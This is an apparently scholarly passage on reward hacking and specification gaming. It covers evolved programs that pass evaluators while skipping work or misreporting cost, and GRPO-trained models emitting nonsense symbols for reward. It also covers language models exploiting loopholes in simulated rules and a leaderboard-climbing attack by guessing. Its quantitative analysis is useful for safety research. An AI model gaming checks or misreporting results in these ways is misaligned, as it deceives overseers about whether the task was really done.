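One way to separate the effect of the model from the effect of selection is to sample many independent programs from the same model, with no parents or history, and compare the best of them with what evolution finds. Oved and colleagues did this in their comparison by tokens, for three evolutionary strategies on five tasks. They ran each strategy 40 times on each task, with 200 iterations per run, and sampled 8,000 independent programs per task.

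They also logged every candidate, so the number of searches is known, unlike in collections of anecdotes. The table shows how often the best program from a search skipped the task or misreported its result.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Searches whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with transactions missing, in the worst case 297 of 300 | 3 of 120 |
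| Planning a data broadcast | Plans that delivered no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning a data broadcast | Plans that misstated their own cost | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | Schedulers that answered only 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | No faulty programs found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | No faulty programs found | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the last two tasks checked the whole output, and no faulty output passed. The model and the strategies were the same for every task, so the differences between tasks seem to depend largely on the evaluators. For the language-model server, a separate check on the share of requests answered removed the faulty programs before the final comparison.

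Rare exploits are easy to miss in a typical study. On the scheduling task, the AdaEvolve strategy produced an almost empty schedule in two of its 40 searches. Oved and colleagues note that most studies run one to three searches. One search would have had a 5% chance of finding this exploit, and three would have had about a 15% chance. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* also uses a large sample, analysing thousands of attempts by agents to improve kernels and algorithms, and scores the results on held-out real tasks.

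Nearly all of evolution's apparent gain in scheduling came from the exploit of leaving transactions unscheduled. AdaEvolve's best score was initially 5.06 times the best from independent sampling. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and counted only those that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02.

The original ratio also shows that independent sampling missed the exploit. Dividing 21,277 by 5.06 gives about 4,200, less than the score of a good complete schedule, so none of the 8,000 independent programs can have been an almost empty one. The small steps available in this task make it plausible that repeated selection makes such exploits easier to find, but the numbers are too small to establish this. Exploits won three of the 120 evolutionary searches, which tried 24,000 programs in all, or one for every 8,000. If independent sampling found the exploit at that rate,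 a set of 8,000 programs would still miss it about 37% of the time.

Once a search had found the exploit, selection multiplied it. In the worst evolutionary search, the exploit filled the top of the population and used up much of the remaining budget. Among 8,000 independent programs, a single almost empty schedule would have remained one bad program, though anyone who kept only the highest scorer would have chosen it.

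Repeated selection added little real performance in most of these comparisons. A step of evolution uses more tokens than an independent sample, because its prompt includes the parent program and some of its rivals, so the same budget allows about six times as many independent samples. With equal budgets and the exploits removed, evolution outperformed independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, the margin was 23 to 28%. These margins are probably underestimates, since the evolutionary searches were still improving when the comparison ended, while independent sampling had mostly levelled off.

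The main experiments used one small model, GPT-5-mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's advantage averaged 30% and was more than 50% on the broadcast task. None of Gemini's winning schedules left out a transaction, but three of its winning broadcast plans listed the wrong cost.

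## Why is selection on a score enough to produce gaming?

Drawing many candidates independently and keeping the highest scorer is about the simplest form of search. The winner's score will usually overstate its true value, even though the search uses no gradient and no candidate descends from another. Under simple assumptions, one can calculate the size of the overstatement.

### The winner is partly lucky

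Suppose each candidate has a true value V, which nobody can observe, and the evaluator adds an error E, so the score is U = V + E. Assume V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58.

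V and E have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so on average each supplies half of the winning score. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 2.29. A candidate picked at random has an expected score and an expected true value of zero, so selection raises the expected true value by about 2.29 but also makes the score exceed the true value by about 2.29 on average. Selecting on V directly would give an expected true value of 3.24.

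The split depends on how noisy the evaluator is. An appendix to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves that when both quantities are normal with mean zero, the expected true value of a candidate is its score multiplied by

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the values, their variance is four times as large, and only a fifth of the winning score reflects actual value.

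This is regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant model with the same sum of goal and noise. They call it the most fundamental of their four variants because no inexact measure can avoid it. The winner tends to fall short of its score, but a candidate with a higher score is still better on average, and trying more candidates still raises the expected value of the winner. *Embedded Agency* describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows the variances can discount the score. In the example, halving every score gives a forecast that is right on average, but the same candidate still wins because the ranking doesn't change.

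This example has no loophole, so it illustrates Goodhart's law but not specification gaming. An exploit is more like a very large error, and the result of selection depends on how often such errors occur.

### When errors have heavier tails than values

Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one. Suppose the true values are still normal, but the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The largest of 1,000 errors will be around 10, and the largest of 1,000,000 will be around 100. The best true value among a million candidates is only about 4.9.

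With a million candidates, the winner almost certainly has an enormous error. Errors are independent of true values here, so choosing the candidate with the largest error is nearly the same as choosing at random, which gives an expected true value of 0. For a high score u, the expected true value is about 4/u, or roughly 0.4 for the best of 1,000 candidates and 0.04 for the best of 1,000,000. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's expected true value therefore rises from 0 and then falls most of the way back, even though the winning score grows about tenfold between 1,000 and 1,000,000 candidates.

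*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for a random choice among all candidates that score above a threshold. If the score's errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected true value of the chosen candidate approaches the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the errors have very light tails and the true values have no upper limit, it grows without bound. Most of the paper is about training language models, but these two theorems require only a cut-off on the score.

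In these examples, strong selection ends up giving no benefit, but it does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a weak Goodhart's law and reserve "strong" for cases where optimising the measure harms the goal. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. For selection to do harm, large errors in the measure have to occur together with low true value, as they often do in exploits. The height that made Sims's creatures fall fast also made them bad at walking, and a schedule that leaves out 297 of 300 transactions scores well because it does almost none of the work. Kwa and colleagues concede that their assumption of independence "seems to be violated in practice".

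They also examined the tails of some real evaluators. They sampled 16,000 answers from a chatbot and scored them with an open-source reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. Even a search that used gradients to look for high-scoring strings of text found only modest rewards. Evaluators made of ordinary code can have much larger errors. In Vesper's circle-packing task, where no valid answer can exceed 2.88, some programs scored above ten billion.

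### Rare exploits and many tries

An evaluator can also be perfectly accurate for nearly every candidate and still fail under heavy selection. Suppose a fraction p of all candidates are exploits that outscore every honest one. As with rare simulator bugs, the chance that at least one turns up in N independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each try has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an exploit, the chance of finding at least one is about 1% in 1,000 tries and over 99.99% in 1,000,000. One is enough, because the search keeps the highest scorer and an exploit outscores every candidate that does the task as intended.

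The table shows how this affects the winner's true value. It also assumes that honest candidates have normally distributed values and score exactly what they are worth, and that exploits are worth 0. The last column gives the earlier example, with normal errors and no exploits, for comparison.

| Candidates tried | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's expected value, with rare exploits | Winner's expected value, with normal errors |
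|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.21 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 3.49 | 2.72 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.61 | 3.10 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | less than 0.01 | 3.44 |

The evaluator with rare exploits gives better results than the noisy one for up to 10,000 candidates, but is useless at a million. A check on 1,000 candidates would have a 99% chance of finding no exploits, in which case the score would match the value perfectly.

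This is extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two kinds. In the first, the measure is a simplification that works well only in the range where people first checked it, as with Punch's model of carbon atoms. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some point; their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Feldt's landing simulator, which recorded enormous forces as zero, failed similarly. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

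Exploits sometimes only tie with honest candidates. If a program either passes its tests or fails them, a wrong program that passes scores the same as a correct one. Drawing more programs then doesn't change the share of passing programs that are wrong, as with the random-search repair tools. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of unit tests. It shows that these false positives limit accuracy no matter how much computing is used. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often fewer than 10. This is probably because a model that can't solve a problem will usually return nothing after a few attempts, but after many it may return a wrong program that happens to pass.

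Evolution departs from the formula because its tries are not independent. Manheim and Garrabrant note that in evolutionary selection, the likeliest new states depend on the states selected in the previous generation. The chance of an exploit is then different at each try. If pₜ is the chance at try t, given that no exploit has appeared so far, the chance of finding one in N tries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

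Whether selection raises or lowers pₜ depends on how the candidates between the starting ones and the exploit score. Suppose an exploit needs five particular changes, and a mutation makes any given one of them once in 100 tries. Making all five at once would take about 10 billion tries on average. If each change raises the score by itself, selection preserves it until the next one occurs, and the whole exploit takes no more than about 500 tries on average. Dropping transactions from a schedule one by one is an example. But if each change lowers the score until all five are present, selection discards partial exploits, and pₜ may be lower than for random draws.

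Manheim and Garrabrant's other two variants need more than selection among fixed candidates. Causal Goodhart requires somebody to intervene in the system, such as a teacher who raises grades by altering them. The candidate program that deleted GenProg's files of correct answers did something similar when it changed the measurement without improving any program. It doesn't fit the definition perfectly, because the candidate intervened and the researchers only selected. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goals, such as a competitor in a contest.

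### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Kaggle hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants receive a set of items, such as photographs, and submit predicted labels for them. Kaggle keeps the correct labels secret. During the contest, it scores each entry on some of these labels and shows the result on a public leaderboard. It saves the remaining labels for the final ranking.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a way to climb the public leaderboard without looking at the items. When every label is either 0 or 1, it works as follows:

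1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that the leaderboard scores at 50% or better.
3. For each item, take a majority vote of the lists that remain, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt tested the attack with 4,000 labels that counted towards the public score and 8,000 that did not. If an attacker submits 1,000 random lists, each will get about 2,000 public labels right, give or take 32. The 500 or so lists in the better half will average about 2,025 right, or 50.6%, which is a negligible advantage for any one list. But because the lists' errors are independent, a majority vote of those 500 gets about 61% of the public labels right.

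On the other 8,000 labels, the vote is right about half the time. The leaderboard's scores contained no information about those labels, so filtering the lists could not improve the guesses for them. The attacker's classifier looks 11 percentage points better than chance even though it has learned nothing about the items.

The best of 1,000 random lists gets only about 52.6% of the public labels right, far below what voting achieves. With k random lists and n public labels, the best single list's advantage over chance grows roughly in proportion to √(log k / n), while Blum and Hardt prove that the advantage from voting grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). Evolutionary algorithms that splice parents together also combine parts of many high scorers, so they could accumulate chance gains in a similar way if they score every candidate on the same small set of tests.

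This attack counts as adversarial Goodhart because the attacker wants a high rank, while the organisers want a good classifier. It works through regressional Goodhart, because the attacker is selecting for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that an adversary can work by making regressional effects worse. An honest entrant who kept every small change that improved the public score would unintentionally do a milder version of the same thing.

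Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when an entry beats the same entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Random lists rarely clear the margin, and each success makes the next one less likely, so the attacker learns very little. The protection is incomplete. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that tries one feature of the data at a time and keeps whichever produced the latest jump in the reported score. In a test with scrambled labels, which no feature could predict, all ten features it selected matched the public labels by chance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) found that adding a little random noise to the scores mostly neutralised the majority attack.

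Real entrants seem to overfit much less than one would expect from this attack. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 entries from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest about photo quality and found little sign of overfitting. They suggest that entrants who use the leaderboard only to check whether an entry is clearly better than their last one are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

### Choosing the best of n answers

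These calculations assume particular distributions of values and errors. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens with a learned evaluator, whose errors nobody had chosen. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Measuring how well the answers selected by its scores match what people want would require human judgements at every level of selection, which would be very expensive.

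Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the expense of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the judgements. Then they had a language model write n answers to each prompt, kept the answer with the highest proxy score, and recorded its gold score.

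As n increased, the average gold score rose and later fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. The researchers plotted this against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers from what the model would normally write. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the average gold score without selection to zero, they found that the gold score R followed the curve

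R = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how much selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1.0 when n was about 147 and fall to 0.66 by n = 60,000.

The researchers chose this formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to all the data would have been. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers made little difference to the gap between proxy and gold scores, though the researchers tried only two sizes. In Vesper, by contrast,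 where the models could read and run the evaluator's code, only the stronger of the two models produced exploits.

One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the answer scored highest by a proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Averages over many prompts were much smoother. The riddle also shows a limit of the experiment, since the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, and most people would not.

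Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the fall. With normal errors that are independent of the true reward, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. The researchers therefore concluded that either the errors had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect contributed. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because strong selection picks answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data, and they thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial ones.

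### What later experiments add

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they took n up to 8,192. The peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), apart from a constant, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Over the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, √(log M) rises by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

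Aouad and colleagues' explanation resembles the calculation with normal errors. They treat the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and the comparisons as limited information about which draws are largest. More selection helps only while there is enough information to guide it, so the right amount depends on how much data the proxy has learned from. They obtained nearly the same results when they gave every answer a weight that increased exponentially with its proxy score, instead of keeping only the top answer. Neither procedure used a gradient to select answers. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

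The true reward does not always rise and fall smoothly as n increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the fall was more pronounced when the proxy had less data or noisier labels. In some cases, the true reward fell from the start. In others, it fell or stayed flat and then suddenly improved at large n, a pattern that a formula with a single peak cannot describe.

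Selection can also do harm when scores are not heavy-tailed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems where each answer is either right or wrong, and treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring right and wrong answers. It finds that normally distributed scores can produce reward hacking if the scores of wrong answers vary enough.

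Suppose half of all answers are right. The scores of right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Right answers score higher on average, so a little selection helps. But about 2.3% of wrong answers score above 4, compared with 0.13% of right ones, so an answer that scores above 4 is about 17 times as likely to be wrong as right. With a large enough n, best-of-n will nearly always choose a wrong answer.

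*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to make selection safer without changing the reward model, by adding pessimism to best-of-n. It notes that an older remedy, combining several reward models, reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

### The same proxies under reinforcement learning

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also trained language models against the same kind of proxies with PPO, a policy-gradient method. The gold score again rose and then fell, but along a different curve:

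R = d(α − β log d).

This formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

Reinforcement learning appeared to improve and then worsen the gold score more slowly than best-of-n when both were plotted against KL divergence. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the two methods change a model's answers in different ways. Best-of-n stays close to what the model would normally write, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the one before, and its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, though some of that growth may be unrelated to the reward.

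Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a wider gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

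## Is the same score gamed less when the gradient is removed?

Similar exploits occur with and without gradients. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows came from MAP-Elites, which Antoine Cully and colleagues used in 2015 to collect fast gaits. In 2024 Sumeet Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with a policy-gradient method, and it learned to slide along on its hips. The comparison is imperfect because Batra's method, like MAP-Elites, also keeps a collection of different behaviours, which encourages unusual ways of moving. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their wider collection of cases that surprising solutions are "not merely an isolated artifact of evolutionary computation".

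Anecdotal parallels like this show that gradient-based and gradient-free search can both find the same kind of exploit, but not whether they find it equally often. Comparing the rates requires running both methods on the same score with the same evaluator and counting the runs that game the score.

### Short answers and nonsense symbols

*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, by Xin Qiu and eight co-authors, comes closest to making this comparison. Two of the co-authors are Babak Hodjat and Risto Miikkulainen, whose earlier experiments produced the multiplexer rules that looked too short and the robot arm that lost its main motor. The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, to give shorter answers. Some runs used evolution strategies (ES), and others used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method. GRPO draws a group of answers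 to the same prompt, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|,

counted in characters. Training used only two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with "8" as the shortest correct answer. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The listed answer was "No", although "Yes" follows from the premises. This made little difference, because the reward used the listed answer only for its length. On the first prompt, "8", "7" and "#" all earn the best possible reward.

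Developers usually restrain GRPO with a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. Qiu's team tried β = 0 and ten values from 0.01 to 1. ES had no penalty and scored 30 randomly perturbed copies of the model in each of its 1,000 iterations. GRPO drew 30 answers per prompt. The team ran every setting with four random seeds.

With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes learned to give short answers made of nonsense symbols. The team saw no such answers from ES. The table lists the settings whose mean reward exceeded 0.85, on a scale where 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means an error of 2,000 characters. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

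| Method | KL penalty β | Mean reward | Mean KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None seen |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | No penalty | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None seen |
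| ES, σ = 0.0015 | No penalty | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None seen |

ES earned about as much reward as GRPO or more, usually with less drift from the original model, and its results varied much less between runs. The team reports that rewards varied 15.5 times as much under GRPO, but this compares the largest GRPO figure in the table with the smallest ES figure. The smallest GRPO figure is still almost five times the largest ES figure.

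The February 2026 version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* still claims that ES is less prone to reward hacking. It compares ES with several newer reinforcement-learning methods on arithmetic and mathematics, but its conciseness experiment still compares ES only with GRPO. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, lists the paper among its 2026 posters, and the poster still credits ES with "less tendency to reward hacking". The paper's impact statement goes further, calling ES "inherently less susceptible" than gradient-based methods and adding that it may therefore be less likely to strip a model of its ethical guardrails.

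### What else differed between the runs

One task gives little support for the word "inherently", and the number of runs is also small. Even if all 12 ES runs (three noise levels, four seeds each) were clean, a method that hacked this reward in one run out of five would still produce 12 clean runs about 7% of the time.

The table also omits the runs that matter most. Qiu's team excluded every model that had hacked the reward, so the first two rows average only the GRPO runs that had not, and the table doesn't show how high the hacked runs scored. A model that answered each of the eight test questions with one meaningless symbol would miss the right length by less than 2 characters on average and score 0.999. The best ES setting averaged 0.919, which corresponds to an error of about 160 characters. The hacked GRPO runs may therefore have reached scores that ES did not.

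Some evidence in the same paper supports this reading. At its two lowest learning rates, GRPO barely changed the distribution of rewards. It pushed most rewards close to the maximum only at the highest learning rate with little or no penalty, a combination that the team warns often breaks the model. So GRPO gamed the score where it optimised hardest. But on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, ES raised the same 7-billion-parameter model to 66.8% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for the best reinforcement-learning method, so ES is not simply a weak optimiser. A stronger search also need not end in nonsense, since the shortest correct answers would score the maximum of 1.

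KL divergence is a weak substitute for checking the answers. The team reports that it correlates strongly with how well a model answers questions, which is probably true when most of the drift from the original model is damage. But a model has to drift to learn anything. If the original model answered only "8" one time in three, a model trained to do so every time would have a KL divergence of log 3, or about 1.1, on that prompt, even though nothing had gone wrong. In the table, GRPO with β = 0.0167 drifted further on average than any other setting, but the team saw no nonsense from it. The well-behaved GRPO runs with no penalty drifted about as far as ES with the larger noise.

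The two methods also generated their training answers differently. Under ES, each perturbed copy of the model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. GRPO sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities. If every iteration used both prompts, GRPO sampled about 60,000 answers in a run. A nonsense symbol that the model would produce in one of every 10,000 answers would then have a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once. A greedy copy would produce that symbol only if a perturbation made it the most likely next token.

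The methods also differ in what happens after the symbol appears. Suppose 29 answers in a group of 30 miss the right length by 100 characters and one nonsense answer hits it exactly. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the nonsense answer gets a weight of √29, or about 5.4, while each of the others gets about −0.19. It then raises the probability of the tokens in the nonsense answer. If that answer is a single token, the whole increase goes to that token.

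ES standardises its scores in the same way, so a lone lucky copy also gets a weight of 5.4. But the weight then applies to a random change in all 7 billion parameters. With the team's learning rate of σ/2, the update is

(σ/2) × (5.4/30) × ε ≈ 0.09 σε,

where ε is the random direction that produced the lucky copy. The model moves only 9% of the way towards that copy, and the other 29 copies add small changes of their own. Unless many copies find the exploit, it will probably disappear again.

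Qiu's team offers much the same explanation. It argues that adding randomness at every token raises the chance of sampling "a single hacking action", whereas ES adds it once, to the parameters. This explanation is about where a method adds noise, and a method could add it in either place with or without a gradient. The experiment tested two of these four combinations.

| | Random choice of tokens | Random changes to parameters |
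|---|---|---|
| Uses a gradient | GRPO: sometimes nonsense | Policy gradient with parameter noise: not compared |
| Uses no gradient | Best-of-n: not compared | ES: no nonsense seen |

Parameter noise can be combined with policy gradients, as researchers have done in other settings. Token sampling can also be tested without a gradient, by sampling 60,000 answers from the original model and keeping the one with the best length. This search would be as likely as GRPO's first draws to produce a nonsense symbol. The symbol would tie with "8", so the winner would depend on how the program broke ties. If ES started to produce nonsense once its copies sampled their tokens, or if GRPO stopped when the noise moved to its parameters, the gradient could hardly be the cause.

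### How far the trained models drift

Later work complicates the claim that ES stays closer to the original model. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with ES and with GRPO on four tasks: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions, and yes-or-no questions about a text. They turned off GRPO's KL penalty for a cleaner comparison. With 100 iterations per task, ES was less accurate than GRPO on chemistry and more accurate on the other three tasks. With 300, it was more accurate on all four.

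After training on Countdown alone, the model's Countdown answers had drifted by 0.21 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) under ES and 0.38 under GRPO, which agrees with the earlier result. But when Hoy and colleagues trained one model on the four tasks in turn, ES caused more drift than GRPO on the tasks not being trained. Training on mathematics, for example, shifted the chemistry answers by 0.62 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. On average, drift on the other tasks was 53% of the drift on the task in training for ES and 23% for GRPO. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were three seeds and the standard deviation for ES was 41 percentage points.

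Some of this drift was damaging. By the end of the sequence, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES, while GRPO finished at 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Hoy and colleagues also cite work by Abdi and others in which ES caused much more forgetting than GRPO in two smaller models.

Hoy and colleagues trace the drift to the way ES updates a model. Most of the parameters have little effect on the reward, but ES changes them anyway. With standardised scores, each update moves such a parameter by a random amount of about α/√N, where α is the learning rate and N the number of perturbed copies. Random steps partly cancel, so after T updates to d parameters, the model's total distance from its starting point is about

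α√(dT/N).

Their settings were α = 0.00075 and N = 30. With about 4 billion parameters, the formula gives a distance of 86.6 after 100 updates and 173.2 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. Almost all of the movement was therefore a random walk unrelated to the score. GRPO reached similar accuracy after moving 1.0 on the first task and 1.8 over all four tasks.

This makes KL divergence even harder to interpret as a sign of gaming. A model can drift because it has found a loophole, but an ES model also drifts because its parameters wander. The four tasks have checkable right answers, so the results are better evidence about forgetting than about exploits. They also weaken one reason for expecting ES to be safe, that it leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

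### Climbing an average of nearby scores

Qiu's team has another explanation for the absence of hacking, which is that ES optimises a whole cloud of models around the current one. If θ stands for the parameters, R(θ) for their reward and ε for random noise from a normal distribution, ES tries to raise the average reward of the cloud:

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)].

The slope of this smoothed score is

∇J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε) ε] / σ.

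The right-hand side contains only scores and random numbers, so ES can estimate it by averaging over its perturbed copies.

Smoothing penalises exploits that stop working when the parameters change slightly. Suppose a model has one parameter and the reward is zero except on a spike of height 10 and width 0.01. With noise of σ = 0.1, a perturbed copy of a model at the centre of the spike stays on it about 4% of the time, so the smoothed score is about 0.4. A spike of the same height but width 0.1 catches 38% of the copies, for a smoothed score of 3.8. The table adds a broad plateau, representing an honest solution, and a smaller amount of noise. Each feature is considered alone.

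| Feature | Height | Width | Smoothed score at its centre, σ = 0.1 | Smoothed score at its centre, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plateau | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fragile exploit | 10 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Robust exploit | 10 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 10.0 |

With the larger noise, ES would rank the robust exploit first, the honest plateau second and the fragile exploit last. With the smaller noise, it would rank both exploits above the plateau. A search that keeps its single best candidate, as most evolutionary algorithms do, would score both exploits at 10 at either noise level. Smoothing is therefore a property of ES and not of gradient-free search in general.

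The protection grows quickly with the number of directions in which an exploit needs precise values. For the fragile spike, each further direction with the same width multiplies the smoothed score by about 0.04, so two directions leave 0.016 and three leave 0.0006. A language model has billions of parameters, and ES would be practically unable to detect an exploit that depended on the exact values of many of them. But many exploits don't need precise values. Sims's towers fell over whether they were slightly taller or slightly shorter, and a cache policy that returns the whole list does so regardless of how it ranks the tokens. Even a fairly unreliable exploit can survive averaging. The evolution strategy that broke Q\*bert did so in only some of its test games.

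The height of the spike also matters. Some of Vesper's faulty circle packings scored above ten billion, and 4% of ten billion is 400 million. Standardising the scores, as Qiu's team did, limits the effect of height because one copy in a group of 30 cannot have a weight above about 5.4.

Policy-gradient methods also optimise an average reward, taken over the answers that the model might sample, so the team's description of reinforcement learning as optimising "a single solution" is only partly right. The important difference may be that a policy can reduce its own randomness. An exploit that appears in one answer out of 1,000 at first contributes only a thousandth of its reward to the average. As training makes the exploit more likely, that share can rise to nearly the full reward. ES with a fixed σ cannot narrow its search in this way, because its copies stay equally scattered throughout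 training. CMA-ES can, because it adapts its noise, and it did learn to exploit the imitation of Doom.

In 2018, Joel Lehman, Jay Chen, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley trained a network of nearly 167,000 parameters with ES and with finite differences, a method that estimates the slope at one point by changing the parameters very slightly. Both methods use only scores, so the comparison separates the effect of smoothing from the effect of removing gradients. According to *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, the networks from ES withstood changes to their parameters better because ES had optimised the average score of a population rather than the score of one network. The advantage therefore came from averaging over large perturbations, and a gradient-based method could in principle gain it by averaging in the same way.

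Hoy and colleagues' measurements are loosely consistent with this. When they moved the original model along GRPO's path, accuracy rose within a very short distance and fell soon after they passed the trained model. Along the ES path, accuracy changed much more gradually. But they attribute this largely to the random walk, which adds many changes to the ES path that have no effect. They also found that models partway between the ES and GRPO solutions did about as well as either, so the two methods seem to have reached the same broad region on these tasks.

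Qiu's team concedes that there is still no direct evidence for the smoothing explanation. One test would be to reduce σ on a score with a known exploit and see whether ES starts to find the exploit. The team tried a smaller σ, 0.0005, but that setting doesn't appear among those that passed the 0.85 cut-off. Because the learning rate was always half of σ, a smaller σ meant both less smoothing and shorter steps, and the result can't separate their effects.

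### Finding loopholes in simulated regulations

The conciseness score had one obvious loophole. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 72 simulated sets of rules that contained many. Thirty-two sets came from real regulations with later amendments removed, 20 had loopholes that the researchers planted, and 20 retold the planted cases in invented worlds. A language model read the rules and the scoring scheme and proposed a plan. A second model translated the plan into actions, applied the simulated consequences and scored the outcome. When a plan succeeded through a loophole, the system added a rule against it and the search continued.

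The policy-gradient method was a variant of GRPO. EvoPrompt, the evolutionary baseline, kept the model's weights fixed and asked a language model to combine and alter a population of candidates. The other two baselines, best-of-n and repeated prompting, also kept the weights fixed. Best-of-n sampled all its plans in one pass without the new rules, and repeated prompting showed the model the growing list of rules. All four methods were allowed the same number of plans. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

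| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
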